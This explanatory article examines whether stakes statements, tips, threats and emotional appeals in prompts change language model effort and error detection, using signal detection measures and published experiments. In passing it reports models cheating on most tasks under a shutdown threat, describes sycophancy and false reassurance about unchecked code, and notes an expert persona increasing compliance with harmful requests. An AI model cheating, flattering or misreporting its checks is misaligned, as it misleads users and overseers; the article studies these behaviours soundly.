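# How Stated Stakes in a Prompt Change Language Model Effort and Error Detection

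## What counts as stating the stakes, and how effort and error detection are measured

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. People use these models to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, review software that somebody else has written. Many users add a sentence about what depends on the result, such as that a missed bug will expose customers' data, that someone's job depends on the answer, or that another model will take over if this one fails. The habit comes from dealing with people, who often take more care when more depends on them. Researchers have tested whether it also works on language models, using exam questions, coding tasks and the detection of vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit.

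After a warning, a model may report more faults because it examined the code more closely or because it became more willing to call any code faulty. It may also write a more serious-sounding report after the same quick reading. Telling these cases apart requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

### One function, six prompts

Take a short function in the language C that stores a user's name:

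```c
int set_name(char *name) {
    char buf[64];
    if (strlen(name) > 64) return -1;
    strcpy(buf, name);
    return save(buf);
}
```

The array `buf` has room for 64 characters. C ends every string with a zero byte, so a name of exactly 64 characters needs 65 places. The length check accepts such a name, and `strcpy` then writes one byte past the end of the array. A hurried reader can miss this error because the code does check the length.

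A user who wants the function reviewed might write only, "Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable." Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models this exact neutral prompt in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. The breach warning in the table below is slightly shortened from the same paper, and the other additions are illustrations.

| What the user adds to the request | Kind of wording |
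|---|---|
| Nothing | Plain request |
| "Failing to identify vulnerable code can result in a security breach" | Stakes statement |
| "There is a $200 tip for a correct review" | Incentive (reward) |
| "If you get this wrong, we will replace you" | Incentive (penalty) |
| "Check carefully" | Effort request |
| "We think this is safe" | Hint about the expected answer |

A stakes statement describes the good or bad consequences that depend on the quality of the answer, without changing the task. An incentive promises the model or somebody else a reward or penalty for the result. An effort request directly asks the model to put in effort. A hint reveals the verdict that the user expects or that somebody has already reached. Hints can also come from other software, as when Shahriar and colleagues told the models in one condition that an automated security analysis had marked the code SAFE.

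Some sentences are borderline, such as "My job depends on this," which reports a consequence, but one that an employer would impose as a penalty. It seems best to count such sentences as stakes statements unless the writer is the one promising the penalty.

Prompts that mix a stakes statement with other cues cause more trouble than border cases. "This is critical for the launch, so go through it line by line; the auditors were happy with it" contains a stakes statement, an effort request and a hint. If the verdict changes, we can't tell which of them changed it. Experiments often have a milder form of this problem. The breach warning is an example of loss framing, which describes a task by the harm of failing at it. Shahriar and colleagues compared it with a gain-framed sentence, which describes the benefit of succeeding, in this case that correctly identifying safe code keeps development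 moving and prevents delays from false alarms. Both sentences state stakes, but the warning mentions only missed flaws and its counterpart mentions only false alarms, so the model can also infer from each which kind of mistake is worse. In another pair of prompts, the same researchers asked models either to verify that code follows secure coding guidelines or to identify violations of them, and they acknowledge that these are different tasks.

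### Counting the work

Effort means the work a model does before it answers. Many current models write out intermediate steps before the visible reply, using reasoning tokens, each a word or part of a word. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem. Developers pay for the tokens but cannot read them through OpenAI's API, which returns the exact count with each response. An experimenter can therefore compare the count under a plain prompt with the count under a breach warning without seeing the reasoning.

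When a model can use tools to open files, run programs and act on the results, thinking is only part of its work. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes effort in Anthropic's coding assistant as the overall amount of work the model does: how many files it reads, how much it verifies, and how far it continues through a long task before returning to the user. For the function above, useful effort might be a single test run with a 64-character name and a memory checker switched on, which would settle more than a thousand tokens of deliberation would.

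Developers can also set effort directly. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max", depending on the model. It lists security and code review among the common uses of the second-highest level, but advises developers to use that level only when their own tests show a clear benefit. Anthropic's *Effort*, which documents the equivalent control for the Claude models, lists levels from "low" to "max" and describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects thinking, tool calls and visible text. At a low setting, a model still thinks about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher one. In long agent tasks, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at a low setting.

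According to Hallie, the effort level is sent to the model alongside the prompt, and training has taught the model how thorough to be at each level. Since the model responds to this setting as it does to the words of the prompt, a sentence about a breach could conceivably raise effort too. But Anthropic trained its models on the effort levels deliberately, and it would take experiments to show whether training also taught them to work harder when a prompt mentions a breach. For shallow reasoning in Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic advises raising the setting. For developers who must keep it low, the company suggests adding a sentence that tells the model to think carefully, which requests effort without stating any stakes.

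Anyone repeating an experiment on a newer model needs to check its default effort level. If the developer doesn't set one, Claude Opus 5 runs at "high" and Claude Opus 5.5 at "medium", so the same script runs one level lower on the later model.

The length of the final report is a poor measure of effort. According to Anthropic, the effort setting on Claude Opus 5 controls how much the model thinks but does not reliably shorten the visible answer, and on Claude Fable 5.2 it barely changes the length of replies. Anthropic tells developers who want a longer or shorter reply to ask for one in the prompt. A model can therefore write a three-page security review after very little checking, or a two-line verdict after an hour of tests.

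Reasoning tokens are better evidence of how much a model worked, but still weak evidence that it worked well. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models on puzzles, found essentially no correlation (r = −0.05) between token count and a measure of reasoning efficiency. Kimi K2 consistently used the most tokens, but GPT-5 was the most accurate at every difficulty and also the most economical. Longer runs tended to end in wrong answers, largely because hard puzzles produce long runs. A fair comparison therefore keeps the function fixed and changes only the prompt.

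*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes measuring effort by the "deep-thinking ratio" rather than by length. A model computes each token through a stack of layers, and the ratio is the share of tokens whose prediction keeps changing until the deeper layers. Computing it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

Hallie gives users a rough way to diagnose wrong answers. If the model skipped a file or did not run the tests, more effort may help. If it had everything it needed, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong, the user needs a more capable model. A stakes statement that works by raising effort could only help with the first kind of failure.

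### Counting real finds and false alarms

Suppose a model reviews 100 faulty functions and 100 sound ones, and flags some of each. Its recall is the share of faulty functions that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of sound functions that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged functions that are faulty.

Under the plain prompt, the model flags 60 faulty functions and 40 sound ones. Under an alarming prompt, it flags 80 faulty functions and 60 sound ones. For contrast, the last column shows a prompt that did improve the checking.

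| | Plain prompt | Alarming prompt | Better checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions flagged, of 100 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Sound functions flagged, of 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Recall minus false positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.09 |

Recall and the false positive rate both rise by 20 points under the alarming prompt. Of the 140 functions now flagged, 80 are faulty, so precision falls from 0.60 to 0.57. An experimenter who looked only at faulty code would miss the extra false positives and call the warning a success.

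Precision is a limited measure because it depends on how common faults are. In a collection of 10,000 functions with 100 faulty ones, the same reviewer would find 60 real faults among 4,020 flags under the plain prompt and 80 among 6,020 under the alarming one, for a precision of 1.5% and 1.3%. Precision is lower than before because a smaller share of the code is faulty, even though the reviewer is no worse. Evaluations therefore need a measure of discrimination, meaning how well a reviewer separates faulty from sound code regardless of how readily it flags code in general.

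The simplest such measure subtracts the false positive rate from recall. A reviewer who flags at random scores 0, and so does one who flags everything. In the toy case the difference is 0.20 under both prompts.

The other measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) presents the theory as applicable to any area of psychology in which two types of stimuli must be told apart. In this theory, the reviewer gives each function a suspicion score. The scores of sound and faulty functions form two bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for the faulty functions. The reviewer flags every function that scores above a threshold. If the two averages are far apart, the reviewer can catch most faults with few false alarms, but no threshold achieves this when the curves nearly coincide.

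The distance between the averages is d′, in units of the standard deviation, the usual measure of a bell curve's width. To get it from the observed rates one needs the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give the formula

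d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H, the hit rate, is recall, and F, the false alarm rate, is the false positive rate. McMaster University uses the example of a hit rate of 0.75 with a false alarm rate of 0.10. The z-values are 0.674 and −1.282, which puts the averages about 1.96 standard deviations apart. For the plain prompt in the toy case the sum is 0.253 + 0.253, or 0.51. For the alarming prompt it is 0.842 − 0.253, or 0.59.

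The criterion c measures the position of the threshold. OpenWetWare, a wiki of laboratory methods, gives it as −(z(H) + z(F))/2. Zero means the reviewer has no bias toward or against reporting a fault, and a negative value means the reviewer needs little suspicion to report one. c is 0 under the plain prompt and −0.55 under the alarming prompt, so the alarming prompt makes the reviewer much more willing to flag faults but changes discrimination only slightly.

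d′ changes even though the simple difference does not, because d′ gives more weight to percentage points near 0 or 100%, while subtraction treats them all alike. If the alarm had only lowered the threshold, 60 false alarms would have come with about 78 correct detections, but the toy model made 80. With only 100 functions of each kind, the standard error of each d′ is a little under 0.2, so a change of 0.08 is too small to support much of a conclusion.

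Some vulnerability detectors have high recall but almost no discrimination between vulnerable and benign code. *PrimeVul*, a standard test set, pairs vulnerable C and C++ functions with benign counterparts. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports that the detector GPTLens reached a recall of 78.16% on it, with a false positive rate of 74.71%. These rates differ by 3.45 points and give a d′ of about 0.11. In *VulTriage* (2026), two other detectors called nearly every function vulnerable, so their recall was very high, but neither judged both functions correctly in any pair. Prompt wording can push a language model in that direction, as Shahriar and colleagues found when recall and false positives rose together.

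Signal detection theory, which was made for human perception, has a central assumption that manipulating response bias moves the threshold (the criterion) without changing discrimination (d′). *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption in language models. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 usable comparisons, while d′ did so in only 3, with an average change of 0.10. Even the order of the answer options moved the criterion. These results support using the two measures together, but a model's threshold should not be treated as a fixed trait, because it also depends on the prompt. The study manipulated only base rates and answer formats, and a breach warning might have a different effect.

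A lower threshold for flagging code can be reasonable. If missing a flaw is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, and correct verdicts do no harm, a sensible reviewer flags every function with more than a 10% chance of being faulty. A user who mentions a possible breach may want this. But it is wrong to describe the result as better detection, because the reviewer catches more flaws by also raising more false alarms.

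All these figures also depend on what counts as finding a flaw. A model might call `set_name` vulnerable because of something harmless in `save`, and if only verdicts were scored, that would count as a correct detection. Shahriar and colleagues asked each model for a location and a short explanation so they could check which flaw it had reported.

### Sycophancy, reassurance and diligence

The last prompt in the first table, "We think this is safe", raises a different problem, sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular version of this definition, in which a model favors responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones.

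Researchers disagree about whether an answer must be wrong to count as sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim is false, as in "18 − 12 = 5". *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires a cue from the user, a shift towards that cue and a resulting loss of epistemic integrity, but the answer may still be correct. For code review, the narrower definition is easier to score, but only the wider one covers a model that correctly calls a function safe just because the user did.

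A changed verdict is not enough to show a change in either effort or error detection. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a prompt written to provoke sycophancy may contain valid evidence, in which case changing the verdict is a rational update. For example, "we think this is safe" should carry some weight if the people who think so have tested the function for a year, but very little if they have only glanced at it, and the statement doesn't include that information.

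Reassurance means reporting that work is sound when the checks done do not support that conclusion. It overlaps with sycophancy, but it can occur even when the user has offered no opinion. For example, a model that opens one file out of three and writes that it has reviewed the whole module is giving reassurance, even if the module turns out to be fine. Alarm in a prompt can produce the opposite failure. A user who warns of a breach seems to expect bad news, and a model may list doubtful faults to meet that expectation.

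A model is diligent if it actually checks the work, finds real faults and reports truthfully on what it did. Evaluators need separate evidence for each part. They can use the record of tool calls to see whether the model checked, and test it on both known faults and fault-free controls to see whether it finds real faults. They can then compare its report with the record to see whether the report is true. Detecting sycophancy takes a further step, such as giving the model the same code with opposite hints.

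### When higher stakes bring effort without accuracy

People state the stakes because they believe that higher stakes increase effort and that more effort reduces mistakes. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested both links by giving 1,236 students in Nairobi problems with objectively correct answers that people are known to get wrong. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. In other problems, students had to give the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, or make an estimate just after seeing an irrelevant number.

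Everyone began with problems that carried no bonus. The researchers then randomly assigned sessions to a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130) for a correct answer. The larger bonus exceeded the median participant's monthly income. The laboratory had a strict rule against deceiving participants, the instructions stressed that the payments were real, and about two-thirds of participants could later recall the exact amount. Both bonus groups were also asked to answer "to the best of your ability", so the difference between them was the size of the bonus.

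Response times were almost the same with no bonus and with the small one, but rose by about 40% under the large bonus (24% to 52%, depending on the task). Accuracy was statistically significantly higher than under the small bonus only on the bat-and-ball type of question, where correct answers rose by about ten percentage points, from 38%. In the two most abstract tasks, the data rule out an improvement of more than three or four points. Participants were also no more confident under the large bonus. A panel of 68 researchers and students of experimental economics had predicted an improvement of about 25% at each step up in pay.

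Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps when a tempting wrong answer is easy to disprove by checking it. They suggest that on other problems people lack the right approach, and more time does not help them find it. Within each level of pay, an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of solving it. By analogy, a reviewer who does not know that C strings need an extra byte will not find the flaw in `set_name` by looking at it longer.

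The study also states stakes by accident in one version of the card problem, which puts the participant in charge of enforcing the drinking age at a bar and warns "You will lose your job" if the rule isn't enforced. Participants solved this version 57% of the time, against 14% for the abstract version. The familiar setting probably explains most of that gap, as the researchers' interpretation suggests, but the threat and the setting changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

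These results don't predict what a language model will do. The students were working for real money, and their longer response times suggest they believed they would be paid. A model only reads a sentence about money or harm, so any effect on its effort has to come from how training taught it to respond to such sentences. Its effort might not rise at all. If it does, extra tokens may not have the same effect for a model as extra minutes had for a student, particularly when the model can use them to run a test. The tasks also differ. Each Nairobi problem had a right answer to work out, and participants had no general readiness to flag faults that a higher bonus could change. A code reviewer does have such a readiness, so a warning can change its verdicts without changing its effort.

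## Tips, threats and emotional appeals on question benchmarks

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of whether an emotional appeal improves a model's answers. They wrote 11 short additions to a prompt, called the method EmotionPrompt, and tried it on six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4. The most famous addition, "This is very important to my career," is a stakes statement. Most of the others are not stakes statements. For example, "It might be worth taking another look" is an effort request, and another addition is only a request for a confidence score between 0 and 1.

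Li and colleagues used 24 fairly simple tasks from Instruction Induction, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and 21 tasks from BIG-Bench that were supposed to be beyond most models. The BIG-Bench tasks are scored on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 100 for a human expert. Li and colleagues reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench.

### Where the 115% came from

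The researchers started from prompts written by human experts and prompts written by a program called APE. The table gives the average score of the six models and the relative gains calculated from those scores.

| Tasks and original prompt | Nothing added | Average of 11 additions | Best of 11 | Relative gain of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 7.0% |
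| Instruction Induction, machine-written | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 7.4% |
| The same with five worked examples, human-written | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 9.2% |
| The same with five worked examples, machine-written | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 8.4% |
| BIG-Bench, human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 17.3% |
| BIG-Bench, machine-written | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 212.6% |

The first four gains average 8% and the last two average 115%, which matches the headline figures. So those figures seem to describe the best of 11 additions, chosen after the scores were known. The average addition raised scores much less. In the first row it gained 0.33 points, and three of the six models did worse with it, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75% to 78.96%.

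Picking the best of 11 additions produces a gain even if none of them has any effect. If scores vary by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 11 runs will beat the average run by about 3 points.

The 115% figure also depends on a very low starting point. With the machine-written prompts, the models scored 2.39 on BIG-Bench, barely better than guessing, so a rise of about 5 points, to 7.47, more than tripled the score. The human-written prompts scored 10.16 with nothing added, so rewriting the weak prompts would have helped more than adding an emotional appeal.

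It is also hard to attribute any gains to the stakes themselves. The career sentence was the best addition on Instruction Induction but did poorly on BIG-Bench. The best addition on BIG-Bench combined a similar sentence with requests for a confidence score and a brief explanation of the model's reasons.

Li and colleagues also tried the additions on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often lead models to repeat falsehoods, and scored the answers for truth and informativeness. With the career sentence, ChatGPT improved on both. A smaller model, Vicuna, went from 77% truthful answers to 97%, but its informative answers fell from 32% to zero. A noncommittal answer can count as truthful because it makes no false claim. In code review, the reply that any program may contain flaws would be truthful but uninformative in the same way.

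### The Wharton tests

In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in an interview that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", and mentioned physical violence (All-In, *Sergey Brin, Google Co-Founder*, 2025). He made the remark offhand, just after the interviewer said that he gets "sassy" with Google's Gemini and that doing so kind of works for him (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami*).

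That August, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested such claims on a much larger scale in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, a report from the Wharton business school. They compared a plain prompt with eight variations. One was the career sentence from EmotionPrompt. Two promised a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars for a correct answer. Three threatened that the user would punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy if the answer was wrong. The seventh used an email from "Dan" to "Ethan" saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. The last told the model that it was an expert who needed money for their mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor "was killed for not validating their work", and that it would earn a billion dollars for a good job.

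The researchers used two sets of hard questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the subject score 65% on them, and skilled non-experts with free use of the web score 34%. The second set was 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten options, so a random guess has a one in ten chance of being right. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. Each model answered every question 25 times under every prompt, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. On GPQA, that makes 4,950 answers for each combination of prompt and model.

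Threats and tips had no meaningful overall effect. Testing five models on eight prompt variations gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark. Five were statistically significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two per benchmark, so some of these effects are probably real. But 14 of the 15 were in the two Gemini models, and most of the effects were small. On GPQA, for example, the career sentence changed the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 4 percentage points.

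The longest variations had the clearest effects. Both Gemini models scored sharply lower on MMLU-Pro with the shutdown email because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the same benchmark by nearly 10 points. Meincke and colleagues treat this as a quirk of one model, which seems right, since no other variation helped as much. The story also mixes a role, a reward, a threat and an instruction to finish the task fully, so even this gain can't be attributed to the stakes.

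The distraction caused by the email fits a finding by Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*. They gave five open models pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to argue that remote work helps productivity and to argue that it harms productivity. Without any framing, the models usually tried to satisfy both. Adding a phrase about urgency, distress or guilt to one instruction made them more likely to follow that one. The study left out threats and did not measure accuracy, but it suggests that such phrases can change what a model attends to without making it better at the task.

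### How large swings average to nothing

The effects in the Wharton results are much larger on single questions. Some variations raised accuracy on a GPQA question by up to 36 percentage points, and others lowered it by up to 28. On MMLU-Pro, the largest gain was 28 points and the largest loss was 35. Here is an invented example with four questions, each asked 25 times under each prompt.

| Question | Correct, plain prompt | Correct, with a threat | Change |
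|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 25 (40%) | 18 of 25 (72%) | +32 points |
| B | 18 of 25 (72%) | 11 of 25 (44%) | −28 points |
| C | 15 of 25 (60%) | 14 of 25 (56%) | −4 points |
| D | 20 of 25 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 |
| All four | 63 of 100 | 63 of 100 | 0 |

Someone who tried the threat on question A would conclude that threats work, but on question B they would conclude the opposite.

Some of these swings are probably luck. If a model gets a question right half the time regardless of the prompt's wording, the difference between two prompts with 25 trials each has a standard error of about 14 points. Among 198 such questions, around ten would swing by 28 points or more by chance. Many real questions vary less because a model nearly always gets them right or nearly always gets them wrong, but testing eight variations on five models creates many more opportunities for an extreme result.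 Finding out which swings are real would require fresh trials on the questions that moved most.

Even if the swings in accuracy on individual questions were real, they would be of little use to someone with a single question, because Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt. A user could find out only by asking the question many times under both prompts and counting the correct answers, which requires already knowing the answer.

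There may still be some pattern in these effects to exploit. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put short emotional sentences before questions on six benchmarks. The sentences express the user's feelings rather than consequences, although some come close to stating stakes, such as "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here." Accuracy usually changed very little. On grade-school mathematics, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94.97% without emotion and between 94.62% and 95.42% with it. The effects were larger and less consistent on questions about social situations, where the same emotion helped one model and hurt another.

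Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to choose one of six emotions for each question. It gave modest gains that were more reliable than those from any fixed emotion. To train it, they had to try all six emotions on every training question and score the answers against the known solutions. Because the program could choose only among emotional sentences, the gain might come from having six wordings to pick from rather than from the emotion. Six neutral sentences would have been a useful control.

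### Threats and the length of the answer

Accuracy can stay flat while the amount a model writes changes. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, tested seven tones on 570 general-knowledge and academic questions, with ten runs for each tone. They told all the models to show their reasoning step by step. The threatening version warned that after a wrong answer "your environment will be wiped and permanently terminated".

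| Model | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, threat | Output tokens, neutral | Output tokens, threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.84% | 88.72% | 270 | 261 |
| GPT-5-nano | 86.37% | 86.91% | 1,216 | 1,234 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.12% | 88.56% | 800 | 942 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.25% | 87.02% | 1,222 | 1,605 |

Under threat, the two OpenAI models gained less than a point, while the two Gemini models wrote 18% and 31% more and lost between one and two points. The extra text is weak evidence that stakes raise effort, because the prompts differed in other ways. The threat also demanded an instant answer, and the neutral prompt asked for a single letter, which may have kept its answers short. Every other tone, including flattery and plain politeness, lengthened Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's answers even more than the threat did.

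A smaller, informal experiment from 2025 tested nine framings, including a threat, urgency, guilt and flattery, against an unchanged prompt on six open models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. None of the framings helped on GPQA Diamond. Telling the models that this was their only shot, the framing closest to a plain statement of stakes, lowered the median score slightly on GPQA and Python programming, and by 9% on TruthfulQA. The threat raised the programming score by 2.6%, but the experiment ran each condition only once, and the typical standard error was about as large as the gain. In a separate safety test, asking the models to answer as a PhD-level expert made them more likely to comply with harmful requests.

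### Richer answers under threat

Some researchers report large benefits from threats. Samancioglu (2025), in *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models*, collected 3,390 answers from Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini on tasks from translation to medical ethics, and reported improvements of up to 1,336%, the highest being for formal language in policy analysis. The other measures include word counts, the share of analytical vocabulary and similarity to reference texts from the same field, but none is a measure of correctness.

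In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked for a Python function that sorts a list of integers, and it wrote two lines that call Python's built-in sorting function. When it was also told that it was a senior engineer and that failure "could have serious consequences", it wrote a version about 14 times as long. The longer function checks that the input is a list of integers, calls the same built-in function, and then checks that the result is sorted. Samancioglu counts the extra length as a 1,302% enhancement. Both functions return the same result for an ordinary list of integers. The input checks might be useful in some systems, but the count would have been just as high if the additional lines had contained a bug.

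The threat prompt that produced the record figure puts the model's professional reputation at stake, but it also includes a request for effort ("the thoroughness expected of your expertise level"), so the threat alone may not explain the result. Negative effects appeared in about a third of conditions, and benefits in nearly a fifth.

Samancioglu's citations need checking before anyone relies on them. The reference to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* gives the preprint number of a different paper, the EmotionPrompt study. Samancioglu also cites Pichotta and colleagues and Dey and colleagues for the claim that talk of serious consequences had already improved factual correctness or analytical detail. Given the preprint error, it would be wise to read both works before repeating that claim.

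*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on open-ended work. The researchers gave five models tasks such as programming, summarizing and creative writing, preceded by short motivating or demotivating texts. Another language model then rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, including effort. The motivating texts had mixed results, and where they helped, they raised the effort rating more than overall performance. A threatened loss of money had a larger effect than a promised $1,000 reward in every model except Llama, and it consistently lengthened the answers. But the effort rating is the judging model's impression of the finished text, and a longer answer may simply look more effortful.

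The demotivating texts had a much more reliable effect. Telling a model that its task was meaningless, or that there was no point in trying hard, reduced both rated effort and performance. Perhaps the models already work close to their usual best on a plain request, which would leave a prompt more room to lower effort than to raise it.

People's ratings raise a similar difficulty. In the EmotionPrompt study, 106 participants, most of them students, rated GPT-4's answers to 30 questions, and the emotional prompts improved the ratings by 10.9% on average. In one of the two cases where the emotional prompt did worse, the answer used words like "completely" where the plain answer had said "generally". Li and colleagues suggest that stressing the question's importance may have made the model sound more certain, which would be a serious fault in a security review.

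### What multiple-choice accuracy leaves out

The null results on multiple-choice tests are fairly convincing, but they don't settle whether a stakes statement helps in code review, because a multiple-choice question gives a model little to do with extra effort. The correct answer is already on the list, and the models in these tests had no files to open or programs to run. A model can think for longer, but if it doesn't know the chemistry, that may help as little as it helped the Nairobi students. A code reviewer who takes a warning seriously could open a second file and find an error that isn't visible in the first. Zhao and colleagues also caution that effects may be larger or different in open-ended work.

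Multiple-choice tests also can't measure whether a prompt changes how readily a model flags possible problems, because every question has exactly one right option. A warning could double a model's false alarms in a security review without changing its GPQA score.

The models are old as well. Of the five in the Wharton report, three date from 2024, and only o4-mini, from April 2025, was built to reason at length before answering. O4-mini showed one significant difference in 16 comparisons. Kumar and Dobariya tested newer models, but all except GPT-4o were small and inexpensive, and the researchers switched off hidden reasoning in both Gemini models. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the Wharton tests on this year's leading models. The closest result, from an exploratory analysis in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), concerns cheating rather than accuracy.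 Three models, including GPT-5.6, cheated on 67% of tasks under a threat of shutdown and on 68% without it.

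## Promised outcomes against direct requests for effort

The tips and threats in the Wharton tests may have failed because they were the wrong incentives, since a language model has no obvious use for a thousand dollars. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, addressed this possibility by identifying which outcomes each model favors and then promising them for good work.

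The researchers had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, repeatedly choose between two outcomes. Most of the outcomes were lives saved, either of animals or of people from various countries and religions, and the rest were government policies. From each model's choices, the researchers fitted a score for each outcome, called its utility. The larger the gap between two utilities, the more reliably the model should choose the outcome with the higher one. For GPT-5.4 mini, saving 60 giant pandas scored +1.70 and saving one king cobra scored −2.29. The utilities correctly predicted about 94% of the choices on pairs left out of the fitting, so the rankings were quite consistent.

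Some of these rankings were also disturbing. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers' LessWrong forum post about the study, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians. If such rankings drove behavior, a model might do better work for some people than for others without being asked to.

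### Writing for pandas

In one prompt from *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the model enters an essay competition on whether cities should expand bike lanes at the expense of street parking. If its essay wins, a sponsor will fund a conservation program expected to save 60 giant pandas. The matching prompt changes only the outcome. Each pair uses one outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and one from the bottom third.

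The models also wrote abstracts for grant proposals, translations from Chinese, and incident postmortems, which are reports on what caused a technical failure and how to prevent another. The study produced 75 pairs of texts for each combination of seven models, four tasks and four groups of outcomes, for a total of 8,400 pairs.

Three other models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5 mini) judged each pair in both orders, without access to the promised outcomes. Both orders were needed because a judge may favor whichever text comes first. The majority decided each pair's winner, and the researchers left out ties. The win rate is the share of the remaining pairs in which the judges preferred the text named first in the table below, so 50% means no difference.

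| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Effort request against none | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" role against "skilled" role | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

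Promising a preferred outcome made almost no difference. The overall win rate had a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a statistically significant gain.

The interval is better evidence than the finding that none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a gain. More than half of the pairs were ties, leaving 3,865 with a winner, or about 138 per combination. With that many pairs, and after correcting for 28 tests, a combination would need a win rate of about 64% to count as a gain. The lack of gains therefore rules out only large effects, whereas the interval makes even an average win rate of 55% unlikely.

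Widening the gap in utility between the outcomes didn't help much either. In the tenth of pairs with the widest gap, the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time, but the win rate did not rise steadily as the gap grew. In their post, the researchers attribute the 57.3% figure to the policies. The models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low, but they did not write better for policies they ranked high than when no outcome was stated.

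### Could the judges have noticed a difference?

A result like this could arise simply because these models write equally well whatever the prompt, or because the judges can't tell a good essay from a slightly better one. The other three comparisons in the table are positive controls, which test for these possibilities by using the same tasks and judges with a change that should have an effect.

In the first control, both prompts promised to fund a healthcare program at a children's hospital, and one ended with a request for maximum effort. The text written under that request won 76.8% of the time (71.8% to 81.8%), with a significant gain in 25 of the 28 combinations. The three exceptions were all translations. In the second control, the prompts ended by calling the model either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. The text written under "world-class" won 61.2% of the time, with significant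 gains in 10 combinations. So the models could write better than they did by default, and the judges could detect the improvement.

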